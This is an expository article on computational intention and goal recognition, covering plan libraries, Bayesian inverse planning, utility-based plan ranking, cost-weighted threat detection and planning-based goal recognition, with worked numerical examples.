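# Inferring Other Agents' Intentions from Their Actions: Utility Models, Foreknowledge and Responsibility

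## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Intention recognition means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions. Both the agent and the observer may be people, animals or computer programs. Humans do this all day, mostly without effort, and computer scientists have been writing programs to do it since the 1970s. In *State-of-the-Art of Intention Recognition and its use in Decision Making*, Han and Pereira list story understanding, traffic monitoring and care of the elderly among its uses.

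Inferring a goal from behaviour is difficult because one action usually fits several goals. In *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, Kautz (1991) gives the example of someone getting a gun, which could be for hunting or for robbing a bank. An observer might favour hunting because hunters are far more common than bank robbers. Some detail of the behaviour might also make better sense under one goal. A sawn-off shotgun, for example, suggests robbery because it is a poor tool for shooting deer. An observer needs a way to state both considerations exactly and combine them, which the earliest recognition programs lacked.

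### Goals, plans, intentions and utilities

A goal is a state of the world that an agent wants to bring about, and a plan is the series of actions it intends to take to get there. Inferring only the goal is called "goal recognition". Inferring the plan as well is called "plan recognition", and it takes longer. Designers of software assistants often settle for goal recognition, because a quick guess at what the user wants is more useful to them than a slow reconstruction of the user's plan.

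Han and Pereira follow the philosopher Michael Bratman in treating an intention as a commitment, which is more than a wish. An agent that intends something has settled on a course of action and keeps to it unless new reasons make it reconsider. Intentions are worth inferring because this commitment makes the agent's actions easier to predict. Someone who intends to fly to Paris on Friday will probably buy a ticket, which we couldn't predict from a mere wish to see the city.

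Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. When an action has several possible outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. For example, a 50% chance of something worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5. A goal alone covers only whether the agent got what it wanted. Utilities can also include what the agent gave up to get it, which provides much of the evidence about the agent's intentions.

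Two more distinctions matter when we praise or blame an agent. The first is between an act intention, which is an intention to do something, and an outcome intention, which is an intention to produce a particular effect by doing it. The second is between effects the agent intends and effects he only foresees. A man who mows his lawn at seven on a Sunday morning, knowing that the noise will wake his neighbour, has an act intention to mow. If he only wants short grass, her waking is a side effect, neither his goal nor a means to it, and he foresees it without intending it. If he wants to pay her back for last night's party, her waking is his goal. If he wants her up so that she will move her car, her waking is a means, and he intends it even though he doesn't want it for its own sake.

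These three mornings look the same from the street, but they differ in what the man would have done under other circumstances. If he had known that she was away for the weekend, he would still have mowed if he wanted to cut the grass, but he would have stayed in bed if he wanted revenge. Formal definitions of intention are meant to make this kind of test precise, though the trolley problem poses some difficulty for them.

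### Plan libraries and the smallest explanation

Early plan recognition systems used a plan library, a list of the plans an agent might follow. A designer wrote the library in advance and broke each plan into steps. Kautz and Allen gave this approach its standard form in 1986. According to *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999), they defined plan recognition as finding a minimal set of top-level plans that accounts for every observed action.

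Kautz illustrates this with the gun example. His library holds four plans. Hiking requires going to the woods, and hunting requires getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank requires getting a gun and going to the bank, and cashing a cheque requires only going to the bank. The observer learns that the agent has got a gun. Strictly, nothing follows from this, because the library includes the fact that hunters get guns but doesn't rule out people getting guns for no reason at all. So Kautz also assumes that the library is complete, meaning that nobody gets a gun except as a step in one of the listed plans. The observer can then deduce that the agent is hunting or robbing a bank, but not which.

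Then the agent goes to the bank. This still doesn't prove a robbery, since the agent could be cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. Kautz therefore has the observer prefer the explanation with the fewest plans. One robbery explains both actions, whereas the innocent explanation needs two plans, so the observer concludes that this is a robbery. If the observer learns from another source that no robbery is under way, it drops that conclusion and adopts the two-plan explanation.

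This logic is tidy and makes every assumption explicit, but it is an alarming way to judge people. The number of plans needed to explain someone's actions is a poor guide to how likely those plans are, and many hunters presumably stop for cash. Kautz grants the general point, saying that a major strength of the probabilistic approach is that it can treat some plans as more likely than others from the start. He also limits his theory to stereotyped behaviour, in domains where a designer can list every way of achieving a goal beforehand. And he assumes what researchers call keyhole recognition, in which the agent, unlike a typical speaker, is not arranging its actions to make its purpose clear.

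Goldman and colleagues give another example of two explanations that tie. On an imaginary space station, an operator opens an access panel and starts a generator. These actions could be the first steps of a plan to raise the oxygen level or the whole of a plan to increase the power supply. Each explanation uses one plan, so counting plans does not favour either. If the oxygen level has just dropped, the oxygen plan is the better guess. If someone is about to go on a spacewalk, the operator is likelier to want power. The oxygen plan ends with switching on an oxygen generator, so the longer the operator does other things without touching it, the more likely the power plan becomes. Earlier recognisers could not use this last clue because they could not represent an action that the agent had not taken yet.

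### From lists of probabilities to models of choice

In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, Charniak and Goldman (1991) replace plan counting with probabilities. Their program builds a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which facts and events make others more or less likely, and then looks for the most probable plans given the observations. This handles the hunter at the bank if someone supplies sensible probabilities, but it does not explain why the agent would choose one plan over another. In an earlier paper, *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, Charniak and Goldman (1989) say that their program leaves out the decision-making of the agents it interprets, and that they have no idea how to collect statistics for the probabilities it needs.

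Pynadath and Wellman (2000), in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, came closer to modelling the agent's reasons. Their observed agent is a driver on a three-lane highway, whose plan they treat as the result of preferences (how fast to go), beliefs (what the speedometer shows) and abilities. The probability that the driver overtakes depends on both the situation and the driver's state of mind. A driver who prefers to go slower than the car in front will hardly ever pass it, and one close to the intended exit probably won't either. But the designer still writes these dependencies in by hand, and Pynadath and Wellman found that allowing the driver to have any utility function made the computation intractable. They suggest using a short list of driver types instead, such as more and less aggressive drivers.

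The remaining step was to calculate how likely each action is under each goal from what the agent would gain or lose, rather than specifying it in advance. One version is Mao and Gratch's recogniser, which scores plans by their expected utility to the observed agent. Another is inverse planning, described in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). A planner chooses the actions that best serve its goal, so an observer can infer an agent's goal by working out which goal would have led a planner to act as the agent did. With either method, the observer can interpret behaviour in a situation that nobody has listed or collected data on, as long as the observer can work out what a sensible agent would do there.

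Inferring a goal from behaviour relies on an old assumption in psychology. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe it as the idea that agents seek to maximise rewards and minimise costs, given what they believe about the world.

### Bayes' rule and the noisy-rational agent

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two considerations from the gun example:

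$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent has done anything. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if that were the goal. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In Kautz's library, hunting and bank robbery both require a gun, so getting one has a likelihood of 1 under either plan. Seeing the agent get a gun rules out hiking and cheque-cashing, but it leaves the relative probability of hunting and robbery unchanged from the priors.

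The likelihood has to come from somewhere, and here the utilities enter. If the agent always took the best action, a single slip would rule out its true goal for good. Baker and colleagues instead use noisy rationality, on which an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{utility of the action under that goal})$$

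Here exp is the exponential function, and the observer again rescales, this time so that the probabilities of all the agent's possible actions add up to 1. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better option.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork, with goal A to the left and goal B to the right. The value of each direction is minus the length of the walk to the goal the agent wants, which is −4 if it sets off towards that goal and −6 if it sets off the other way. An observer with no prior reason to favour either goal sees the agent take one step to the left.

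With β = 1, an agent that wants A goes left with probability exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)), which is 0.018 / 0.021, or about 0.88. An agent that wants B goes left with probability 0.12. Since the priors are equal, the probability that the agent wants A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. This equals the likelihood only because the example is symmetrical. With β = 0.1, the same step is much weaker evidence. An agent that wants A now goes left with probability 0.55 and one that wants B with probability 0.45, so the observer assigns a probability of only 0.55 to A.

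Evidence accumulates from step to step. If the agent meets a second fork with the same stakes and goes left again, the probability of A rises to 0.98 at β = 1, but only to 0.60 at β = 0.1. The result also depends on the observer's prior. If the observer initially thinks B is nine times as likely as A, the first step at β = 1 raises the probability of A from 0.10 to 0.45, so the observer still slightly favours B.

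### What β assumes about the agent

At β = 0 the agent picks at random, so an observer learns nothing about its goals from its behaviour. As β grows, the agent makes fewer mistakes and the observer becomes nearly certain of its goal after a single step. That confidence is justified only if the agent really is that reliable. If an agent that wants A steps right by mistake, an observer who has set β at 5 will be more than 99.99% sure that it wants B.

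For any β above zero, the rule also assumes that the more utility a mistake would lose, the less likely the agent is to make it. The probabilities depend only on the differences in utility between options, so adding 100 to every option changes nothing. β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the utilities, since doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every probability the same. The rule does not cover an agent with a wrong map, which may consistently take the worse road because its beliefs are false, not because its choices are noisy.

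An observer may also infer a low β because they have considered too few explanations. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. An observer who assumes she has a single fixed destination has to attribute this to erratic behaviour, which means a low β. Her behaviour looks sensible if the observer allows that she may have changed her mind or had a letter to post first.

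Their experiments support this. Sixteen people watched animated "aliens" move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked spots each was heading for. A model in which each alien had one fixed goal matched these ratings with a correlation of 0.82 and fitted best with β at 0.5. A model that let goals change along the way reached a correlation of 0.97, with a best β of 2. The aliens' paths were the same in both cases, so the apparent noise implied by the lower β came largely from the first model allowing too few explanations.

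The high correlation is weaker evidence that people do inverse planning than it looks, because a crude rule that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96. The planning model and the crude rule made different predictions mainly where the last few moves were ambiguous and only the earlier path indicated a goal. In those cases people did use the earlier path, as only the planning model predicts. A study of sixteen people and a few mazes can't settle how humans infer one another's goals, but it does show that the method gives sensible answers when the observer knows the layout and the possible goals.

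### What a judge of responsibility adds

Suppose that the path to the left runs across someone's newly planted seedlings, and the agent tramples them. The observer is 88% sure that the agent wanted A. The owner of the seedlings wants to know whether the agent intended to destroy them or they were just in the way, whether it knew or should have known they were there, and whether it could have gone round. The observer can't answer these questions from the 88% probability. Han and Pereira note that actual intention is a key factor in legal and moral judgments and can make the difference between murder and manslaughter.

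To infer what an agent intended or foresaw, an observer needs to know more than its goal and route. The observer also needs to know which effects the agent believed its action would have, and which of those it was counting on. An agent that tramples seedlings out of hatred for the gardener leaves the same damage as one that didn't see them.

The same calculation partly captures whether an agent was free to avoid an outcome. Suppose a third party threatens to hurt the agent if it goes right, which lowers the value of that path by 100 under either goal. At β = 1, the agent will now almost certainly go left whether it wants A or B. The likelihoods are practically equal, so the observer's probability for A stays at its initial 0.5. The threat gives the agent an excuse for harming the seedlings, and it also means an observer can learn almost nothing about the agent's goal from the step to the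 left.

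## Choosing between plans by what the observed agent values

Different plans often begin with the same actions, so an observer who has seen only the beginning needs another way to choose between the plans. Kautz chooses by counting plans, and Charniak and Goldman by how probable each plan was to start with. In *A Utility-Based Approach to Intention Recognition* (2004), Mao and Gratch proposed comparing how good each plan would seem to the agent who might be following it. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2007), in *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)*, describe this as ranking equally likely explanations by the observed agent's own preferences, assuming the agent is rational. Mao, Gratch and Li (2012), in *Probabilistic Plan Inference for Group Behavior Prediction*, extended the idea by computing each plan's expected utility to decide between competing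 explanations of what a group is doing.

### From a plan library to a ranking

The observer starts with a plan library. In *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, Mao and Gratch (2012) describe a hierarchical library, in which general actions break down into more specific ones until they reach steps that someone can carry out directly. Some general actions can break down in more than one way, so the agent has to choose. In an example from a team training system that Mao and Gratch built, a troop has to support another unit and can send either one squad or two. Both choices support the unit, but sending two squads splits the troop and weakens it. Each effect that matters to the team has a utility, positive for supporting the unit and negative for splitting the troop.

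An observer who doesn't yet know which alternative the agent has chosen can infer only the effects that all the alternatives share (Mao and Gratch, 2005, *Evaluating Social Causality and Responsibility Models*). For example, someone who knows only that the troop is going to support the other unit can conclude that the unit will get help, but not that the troop will split.

Plans can also fail, so each effect needs a probability as well as a utility. The expected utility of a plan is then

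$$EU(\text{plan}) = \sum_{\text{effects}} P(\text{effect} \mid \text{plan}) \times U(\text{effect})$$

The sum covers every effect the agent cares about, including side effects. It uses the agent's own utilities, and strictly it should use the agent's probabilities too, because the observer is trying to reproduce the agent's choice.

Suppose a farmer with rats in his barn buys a large jar of peanut butter. He could mix it with poison or use it to bait traps. Getting rid of the rats is worth 10 to him. Poison works with probability 0.9, but it is certain to kill the barn owls that eat the rats, an outcome he values at −8. Traps work with probability 0.6 and are certain to make the barn smell for a while, which he values at −1.

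$$EU(\text{poison}) = 0.9 \times 10 - 8 = 1$$

$$EU(\text{traps}) = 0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$$

Buying peanut butter fits both plans equally well, so counting plans gives a tie. But the plans differ in expected utility, so the observer should guess that the farmer is going to set traps.

Now suppose the farmer doesn't care about side effects. The −8 and the −1 drop out, leaving poison worth 9 and traps worth 6, so the observer should guess poison. The guess changes only because the observer has a different view of what the farmer values, since the jar of peanut butter and the odds of killing the rats are the same as before.

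A farmer may also care about side effects only partly. If *w* is the weight he gives them, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully, poison is worth 9 − 8*w* and traps are worth 6 − *w*. The two are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43, so the observer only needs to know whether the farmer's weight is above or below that value. Other examples will require more precise estimates, especially when the plans have such similar values that a small error in one utility would reverse their ranking.

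### How sure the ranking makes the observer

A ranking shows which plan is best for the agent but not how confident the observer should be that the agent has chosen it. The observer can get a probability by putting the expected utilities into the noisy-rational rule that Baker and colleagues use. With β = 1, a farmer who cares about side effects chooses traps with probability 0.98, because their expected utility is higher by 4. A farmer who doesn't care chooses poison with probability 0.95, because its expected utility is higher by 3.

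These probabilities serve as the prior in Bayes' rule, so later evidence can still outweigh them. Suppose the observer sees the farmer carry an unlabelled tin into the barn, an action ten times as likely if he is laying poison as if he is setting traps. For the farmer who cares about the owls, the probability of poison rises from about 2% to about 15%. The observer should still predict traps, but with less confidence.

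This also partly answers a question that Charniak and Goldman left open, which was where to find statistics on how often people follow each plan. Bank robberies are rare at least partly because, for most people, a small chance of getting away with the money isn't worth a large chance of prison. An observer who knows roughly what people want can work out, without looking up crime figures, that few of them will rob a bank. But the observer then needs estimates of what people want, which are also hard to get.

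### Where the observer gets the preferences

Mao and Gratch's systems are given the utilities before they observe anything. This is reasonable in a military exercise, where the team has a known task and everyone is supposed to want it done. It is much less reasonable when the observer is watching a stranger in a barn. If the observer thinks the farmer is equally likely to care or not to care about side effects, the probability of traps is the average of 0.98 and 0.05, or about 0.51. That is almost the same as the even odds the observer had from the jar of peanut butter alone.

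In their later model of blame, Mao and Gratch infer agents' intentions from what they say to one another, and use their plan-based method only when the dialogue gives no clear evidence. An order shows what the speaker intends. If the hearer responds by proposing something else, the observer can infer that both of them now know about the alternative, and that the hearer wants it and doesn't intend what was ordered. If the speaker already knew about the alternative when giving the order, the observer can infer that the speaker intends the ordered action and not the alternative.

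If the farmer tells his farmhand to lay poison and the farmhand suggests traps, the observer learns something about the farmhand's preferences that evidence such as the peanut butter could not reveal. However, Mao and Gratch assume that what people say in these exchanges is true and relevant. A farmhand who suspects that the owl society is listening might suggest traps even if he prefers poison.

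The observer could also infer what the farmer values from his earlier choices. If he was equally likely to care or not care about owls, and the observer learns that he used poison last year, the probability that he cares falls from 50% to about 2%. The observer can use this new probability to predict what he will do this year, as long as his values haven't changed. But it can't use a single choice both to infer a preference and to confirm it. Someone who infers from the poison that the farmer doesn't care about owls, and then cites his indifference as further evidence that he used poison, is counting the same evidence twice.

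The 2% also depends on the observer considering only two kinds of farmer. A farmer who loves owls but doesn't know that poisoned rats can kill them will leave the owls out of his calculation, so poison is worth 9 to him and traps are worth 5. A farmer who values the owls' death at +8 gets 17 from poison and 5 from traps. Both will almost certainly use poison, as will the farmer who doesn't care about owls. Seeing the poison makes it unlikely that the farmer knew it could kill owls and minded, but it hardly helps the observer distinguish ignorance, indifference and malice.

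An observer can sometimes tell from an agent's preferences which effect the agent intends. Mao and Gratch reason that an agent who acts voluntarily must intend at least one effect of the action, so if only one effect matters to the agent, that is the intended one. If the farmer doesn't care about owls or smells, the observer can conclude that he intends to kill the rats. If he also wants the owls dead, the observer can't tell from this rule whether he intends one effect or both. Expected utility doesn't help either, because it adds up the values of goals, means and side effects without distinguishing between them.

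### What a plan would cost the observer

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka also attach utilities to plans, but theirs measure how good or bad each plan would be for the observer. In their example, a series of computer commands could be part of a common, harmless task or a rarer plan to take down the system. A recogniser that reports only the most likely explanation will always report the harmless task. The system's owner would also want to know about the plan to take it down, even if it is improbable, because the damage would be so large.

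Their method multiplies the probability of each explanation by its cost to the observer. In one of their examples, a program watches passengers in an airport and tries to spot anyone who puts down a bag and walks off without it. It can see a passenger stop and bend down, but not whether she has a bag. When she stops, the program gives equal probability, 0.5, to her having one and not having one. A passenger who has stopped with a bag puts it down next with probability 0.2, and one who has stopped without a bag picks something up next with probability 0.3. When the passenger bends down, the program calculates:

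- putting a bag down: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- picking something up: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

After rescaling, the probability is 0.4 that she is putting a bag down and 0.6 that she is picking something up. But putting a bag down has a cost of 10 to the observer and picking something up has a cost of zero, so the expected costs are 4 and 0, and the program ranks putting a bag down first.

The passenger is still more likely to be picking something up, even though Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe this as choosing between explanations. If sending a guard would prevent the whole loss, it is worth doing as long as the observer gives up less than 4 to do it. An observer who doesn't need to do anything about the bag should use the 0.6 instead of the 4.

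The observed agent's utilities are evidence about what it will do, because they influence its choice. The observer's utilities usually have no such influence. Suppose the farmer's neighbour is so fond of the owls that losing them would reduce her utility by 100. She knows that he likes them too, so she is 98% sure that he is setting traps rather than using poison. The 2% chance of poison still gives her an expected loss of about 2. If shutting the owls in their nest box for a few nights would keep them safe and reduce her utility by less than that, she should do it. But she should not tell the village that he is a poisoner, because her fondness for owls doesn't affect how likely he is to use poison, unless he knows about it and wants to please or annoy her, in which case it belongs in his utilities.

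This matters for judgments of responsibility, where people often most want to guard against the worst explanation of someone's behaviour. It is reasonable to search a bag that might contain a bomb, even if the probability is far too low to convict its owner of anything.

### When to ignore a dangerous explanation

Weighing danger by probability improved on RESC, an earlier program that Tambe and Rosenbloom built in 1995 for simulated air combat. An enemy plane that turns may be fleeing or getting into position to fire a missile. RESC always treated the turn as preparation to fire, however unlikely that was. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka report that this caused problems and that further rules had to be added to limit them. They argue that their own method can ignore a sufficiently improbable disaster.

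That is true only if the observer does nothing when the expected cost is below some threshold. If the harmless explanation has a cost of zero, any harmful explanation with a probability above zero has a higher expected cost and ranks above it. For example, if a passenger abandoning a bag has a value of −10 to the observer, that explanation outranks her tying her shoelaces even at a probability of one in a million.

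Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka do use a threshold in their test on dangerous drivers. One lane change is ordinary, but a driver who keeps zigzagging between lanes endangers others, so the program adds up penalties over time. They simulated a two-lane road and gave each diagonal move between lanes a penalty of 10 and every other move a penalty of zero. They then generated 100 20-observation sequences of a zigzagging driver and 100 of a driver who stayed in lane. To make the task harder, they gave each observation a 10% chance of putting the car in the wrong lane, which can make a safe driver appear to swerve.

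For each sequence, the program added up the highest explanation cost at each step and called the driver dangerous if the total exceeded the threshold. With the threshold at 50, it caught all the dangerous drivers and cleared 99% of the safe ones. A lower threshold would flag more safe drivers, and a higher one would eventually miss dangerous ones.

These are good results on an easy version of the problem. The simulated drivers either zigzagged or drove straight, and Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka present 50 as a threshold that works well in this case. Half of the sequences came from dangerous drivers, probably a much larger share than on real roads. If one driver in 1,000 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the program would flag about ten safe drivers for every dangerous one. That might be acceptable if flagging a driver means keeping a bit more distance, but not if it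 means taking away their licence.

The airport example is more of a demonstration than a test. In a longer simulated sequence, the passenger walks, stops, bends down and walks on, and the program again can't detect whether she is carrying anything. At the end, the most probable explanation is that she still has her bag, but the one with the highest expected cost is that she has left it behind. This shows that the two rankings can differ for as long as the ambiguity lasts, but not how accurate the program would be with real passengers. For air combat, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka explain how their method would treat the turning plane but report no new measurements.

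### Keeping the calculation fast

A guard or a pilot needs the answer while there is still time to act on it. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka therefore split the work in two. First, one program discards every plan that doesn't fit the sequence of observations, without ranking the ones that remain. A second program then calculates the expected cost of each remaining explanation *X* from the explanations *W* that fitted at the previous step:

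$$\text{expected cost}(X) = \sum_{W} P(W) \times P(X \mid W) \times \text{cost}(X \mid W)$$

The first term is how probable each earlier explanation was, the second is how likely the agent was to move from that explanation to *X*, and the third is how much the observer would lose from that move.

A naive implementation traces the routes from every earlier explanation to every current one, so in the worst case the work grows with the square of the library's size. But many routes share part of their path through the hierarchy. The program can calculate the probability and cost of each shared part once and reuse them, so the work grows only with the library's size times its depth. For a library of 1,000 steps in five levels, that is roughly 5,000 operations per observation instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

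The method is fast but, like Kautz's theory, covers only keyhole recognition, where the agent doesn't adapt its actions to an observer. That assumption fits a careless passenger better than someone planting a bomb, who has good reason to appear careless. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka leave the case of agents who know they are being observed for future work.

The other restriction is the plan library, which Mao and Gratch's approach also needs. If the farmer actually plans to feed the peanut butter to a new cat, but the library doesn't include that plan, the observer will still compare only poison with traps. Changing the farmer's or the neighbour's utilities won't add the missing plan to the library. Ramírez and Geffner avoid the library by using planning algorithms to work out what an agent would do to reach each possible goal.

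## A walker on a map: inferring a destination from the cost of the route

Nobody could write a plan library for walking around a city, because there are too many possible routes. But anyone with a map can work out a good route when they need one. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) gives the observer the same ability. The observer knows where the agent started, which actions are possible and what each one costs, and has a list of goals the agent might have. A planner, a program that searches for the lowest-cost series of actions leading to a goal, works out plans as the observer needs them.

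The observer still has to think of the right goal. If feeding the farmer's new cat isn't on its list of goals, the observer will go on suspecting poison or traps. But it no longer has to list every way of feeding a cat, and it can handle combinations of goals more easily. For Kautz's hunter who cashes a cheque on the way to the woods, the observer can list "hunting and cash" as a goal and let the planner combine the two errands.

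The 2009 method keeps a goal only if some optimal plan for it includes everything the agent has done. This is too strict, because a single wasted step can rule out the agent's true goal. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the problem in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) with a walker on an 11-by-11 grid who wanders to one of six possible destinations. Her route isn't the shortest way to any of them, so the 2009 method rules out all six. Their 2010 method instead gives each destination a probability. Three destinations are the most probable for the first few steps, but by the eleventh step the true one is clearly more probable than the others.

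### Comparing two plans for each goal

For each goal *G*, the 2010 method has the planner find two plans. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O* in the order in which the agent did them. The other is the cheapest plan that leaves out at least one of them or does them in a different order. The observer subtracts one cost from the other:

$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G \text{ with } O) - c(G \text{ without } O)$$

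If the difference is negative, an agent with that goal would have had to go out of its way to avoid doing what it did. If it is positive, the agent has gone out of its way to do it. Ramírez and Geffner assume, as in the noisy-rational rule, that cheaper plans are more likely, which gives

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta \times \Delta(G,O))}$$

The observer multiplies this likelihood by the prior for each goal and rescales the results, as usual.

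Suppose a walker starts at (0, 0) on a street grid, where she can go north, south, east or west at a cost of 1 per step. She is going either to a bakery at (4, 0), four steps east, or to a station at (0, 4), four steps north. An observer considers the two destinations equally likely until the walker takes two steps east.

If she wants the bakery, she can carry straight on, for a total cost of 4. To get there without taking those two steps, she would have to leave the straight line and come back to it, which costs 6. The difference is −2. If she wants the station, she now has to make up for the two steps east, for a total of 8, when she could have got there for 4. The difference is +4. With β = 1:

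$$P(O \mid \text{bakery}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2)} = 0.881$$

$$P(O \mid \text{station}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(4)} = 0.018$$

The probability that she is going to the bakery is therefore 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.018), or 0.98.

An ordinary planner has no option to require particular actions, so Ramírez and Geffner build the requirement into the planning problem. They give each observed action a flag, which is set only if the agent does that action after the flag for the previous observed action has been set. If the last flag is set, the plan includes all the observed actions in order. The observer uses the planner to find the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal with the last flag set, and then the lowest-cost plan that reaches it with that flag unset. Other actions can come between the observed ones, so the observer doesn't need to have seen everything the agent did.

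### What the comparison leaves out

The formula uses only the lowest-cost plan of each kind and doesn't account for how many such plans there are. Suppose four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost, and only one includes the observed actions. An agent choosing among them at random would do those actions a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a likelihood of one half. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation and consider it reasonable when the lowest-cost plan of each kind is unique or the two kinds differ in cost.

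Equally short routes are very common on a street grid. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) describes a map with two shortest routes to one destination and 3,003 to another. The observed moves fit a shortest route to either. The formula rates the two destinations as equally probable, even though a walker heading for the first is much more likely to make those moves because she has so few shortest routes to choose from.

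Running a planner twice for every goal also takes time. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's test problems, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, so the observer needs 40 plans. When the observer had seen half of the agent's actions, a planner that guarantees an optimal plan took an average of about 24 minutes per problem. The true word always ranked first, though on average about two words tied for that rank. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but the true word ranked first only 54% of the time. In a simpler problem about a hacker attacking servers, the quick planner took about four seconds and the true goal always ranked first.

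Each of these averages covers only 15 problems, and the observed behaviour came from plans the researchers generated for known goals. The tests therefore show that the method can recover the goal of an agent that plans much as the observer does, but not that it would work as well on people.

### Using only the current position

Masters and Sardina simplify the calculation for walkers and other agents moving around a map. They first replace the lowest-cost route that avoids the observed moves with the lowest-cost route overall. The two usually have the same cost. For example, if the walker has wasted any steps, the lowest-cost route overall is one she didn't take.

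They then split the cost of her route into the part she has already walked and the part still to come. The part she has walked costs the same whatever her destination is, so it can't affect which destination ranks first. Dropping it leaves

$$\Delta'(G) = c(\text{current position to } G) - c(\text{start to } G)$$

This difference is how much farther the walker is from each destination than when she set off. After two steps east, she is two steps closer to the bakery, so its difference is 2 − 4 = −2. She is two steps farther from the station, so its difference is 6 − 4 = 2. The bakery still ranks first.

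The probability depends on how the observer converts these differences. Ramírez and Geffner's formula is a logistic curve, which levels off as the likelihood approaches 1. Masters and Sardina use the same curve. An observer could instead give each destination a weight of exp(−β × difference) and rescale the weights. With β = 1, the probability of the bakery comes out as follows:

| Cost difference | Bakery | Station | Logistic curve | Exponential weights |
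|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With and without the observed moves | −2 | 4 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| With the observed moves, minus the cheapest route | 0 | 4 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| From the current position, minus the cheapest route | −2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

The current-position method gives the original figure of 0.98 with exponential weights, but only 0.88 with the logistic curve. Dropping the two steps already walked lowers both cost differences by 2. Exponential weights depend only on the gap between the differences, which is still 4, whereas the logistic curve also depends on their size. Masters and Sardina claim only that the ranking stays the same, which is enough for deciding whom to watch. An observer who wants to weigh the probability against the cost of sending a guard has to choose more carefully how to convert cost differences into probabilities.

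In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019), Masters and Sardina apply the method to airport security. A passenger may cross the terminal several times to buy a paper, get coffee and find a toilet. Security staff who know where she came in and where she is now can rank the gates the same way as if they had followed her. They can also calculate the rankings for every point in the terminal before she arrives, and then watch only the places where the gate they are worried about would rank first.

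The simplification also saves time. In the 2017 tests on video-game landscapes and layouts of connected rooms, with walkers who took imperfect routes, the original method averaged 10 to 35 seconds per problem. The current-position method took about 2 to 3 seconds and always ranked the same destination first as the original. Robots need even faster answers, but according to *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023), accounting for all of a moving robot's physical constraints can take many minutes for a single observation and goal. The paper proposes a method that uses geometric approximations to avoid running a planner while the robot is moving.

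### Straight lines and circles

The original and simplified formulas can disagree when every lowest-cost route to a destination includes the observed moves, as with the bakery, which lies due east along a single shortest route. They rank the destinations differently only if the same moves also fit a lowest-cost route to somewhere else. Suppose a walker heads due north and there are three possible destinations, one straight ahead and one on either side of it. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives the highest probability to the one straight ahead, because someone going there had no other efficient way to start. The simplified formulas give all three the same probability.

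Masters and Sardina consider this case unimportant, and it never came up in their randomly generated problems. When they set it up by hand, the original formula gave the middle destination a probability of 0.342, only slightly more than the 0.329 it gave each of the others. But those figures imply a β of only about 0.04. At β = 1, the middle destination would get 0.47 and the others 0.27 each. I also expect real streets to produce this case more often than random maps do.

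Walking in circles causes a different problem, which Masters and Sardina describe in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019). Their walker sets off efficiently towards one of three destinations, then loops back to the same spot. At β = 1, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives her apparent destination a probability of 0.969 before the loop and 0.984 after it. The wasted steps make the observer more confident because the logistic curve compresses the leading destination's advantage when its likelihood is high. The loop makes every likelihood small, and there the curve behaves like exponential weights, which don't compress the advantage.

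With the current-position method, the loop doesn't affect the probabilities. That isn't quite right either, since walking in circles probably makes someone's route less reliable evidence of her destination. Masters and Sardina propose a formula that keeps the ranking of destinations but brings their probabilities closer together as the route becomes more wasteful.

### What people infer from effort

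Baker and colleagues' inverse planning also links the probability of a goal to the cost of reaching it, but does so one step at a time. Ramírez and Geffner point out that this requires the value of every action in every situation under every goal, and a complete record of the agent's actions. Both are easy to get in a small maze. Baker and colleagues showed people some mazes with a gap in the wall and others with a solid wall, so the same moves could be efficient in one maze and wasteful in another.

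Besides the models with fixed and changing goals, Baker and colleagues tried one with subgoals, in which the alien may stop somewhere on the way to its final destination. We need a model of this kind to explain the route of a walker who stops at the bakery before catching a train.

People can also recognise a goal that the agent never reaches. *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction* (Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka, 2013) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-old children an adult trying to pull apart a toy dumbbell. Some children saw the adult succeed, and others saw three failed attempts. When the children were given the toy, both groups pulled it apart about equally often. Children who had seen the adult handle the toy in some other way, or had only seen the toy, were much less likely to do so.

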